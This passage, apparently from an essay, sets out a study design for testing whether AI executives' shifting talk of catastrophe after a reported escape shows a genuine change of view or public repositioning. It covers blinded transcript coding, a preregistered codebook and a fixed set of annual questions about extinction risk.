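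Earlier months can show how much a leader's rate of catastrophe language ordinarily varies. If the rate had jumped as much in six of the previous 36 months as it did in the month after the escape, there would be about a one in six chance of seeing such a jump even if it had nothing to do with the escape.

The most useful evidence would be private messages a leader wrote after he learned of the escape but before the public did, when he had the new information but no public anger to respond to. A worried message to a colleague would point to a change of mind, while calm messages followed by public alarm once the news was out would suggest a change of message. Nobody has published such messages, but the new lawsuit, or a later one, might make some public.

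### A study that could tell them apart

A study designed for this question would need to settle most of its choices before anyone read a transcript.

1. Choose the leaders by a rule and start in 2014, so that the first warnings are included. Add some executives who never warned, such as Huang and Zuckerberg. If their language changes in the same way, the cause is probably something that affects the whole industry.
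2. List every appearance, including the dull ones: essays, hearings, interviews, podcasts, investor calls and court testimony. Record who organised each one, who was listening and whether the leader could have refused. Where there are too many to code, draw a random sample from each setting, and list the appearances that have no transcript.
3. Compare each leader with himself in matched settings, and report the settings separately before combining them.
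4. Publish the codebook in advance. Besides catastrophe, safety and abundance, it should cover present harms, refusals to answer, remarks the leader volunteered, reasons he gave for changing his view, and whether a policy he supports would restrict his own company now.
5. Remove names, companies and dates from the passages and shuffle them. Afterwards, ask the coders to guess the speaker and year for a sample. If they often guess correctly, the blinding has failed, and the results need repeating without the passages they recognised.
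6. Give the private records to different coders who haven't seen the public results. They should note who received each message, who released it and what that party wanted to prove.
7. Write down what each explanation predicts, with probabilities, before the coding starts.

Supporters of each explanation should set its probabilities in advance, so that nobody can claim afterwards that their theory predicted whatever happened. Alexander and Kayser-Bril would be good candidates. For instance, they might agree on a 60% chance that catastrophe language would fall in at least four settings out of five if a leader had changed his mind, and a 20% chance if he was repositioning for the general public. Finding that pattern would move even odds to 3 to 1 in favor of a change of mind. If a result had the same probability under both explanations, it couldn't help to decide between them, and researchers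 wouldn't need to look for it.

Researchers can't learn how AI leaders would have answered questions that nobody asked them in 2018, but they or journalists could start asking every leader the same two questions each year, in the same words: what is the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control by 2050, and what has changed your estimate since last year? They should publish the refusals along with the answers.
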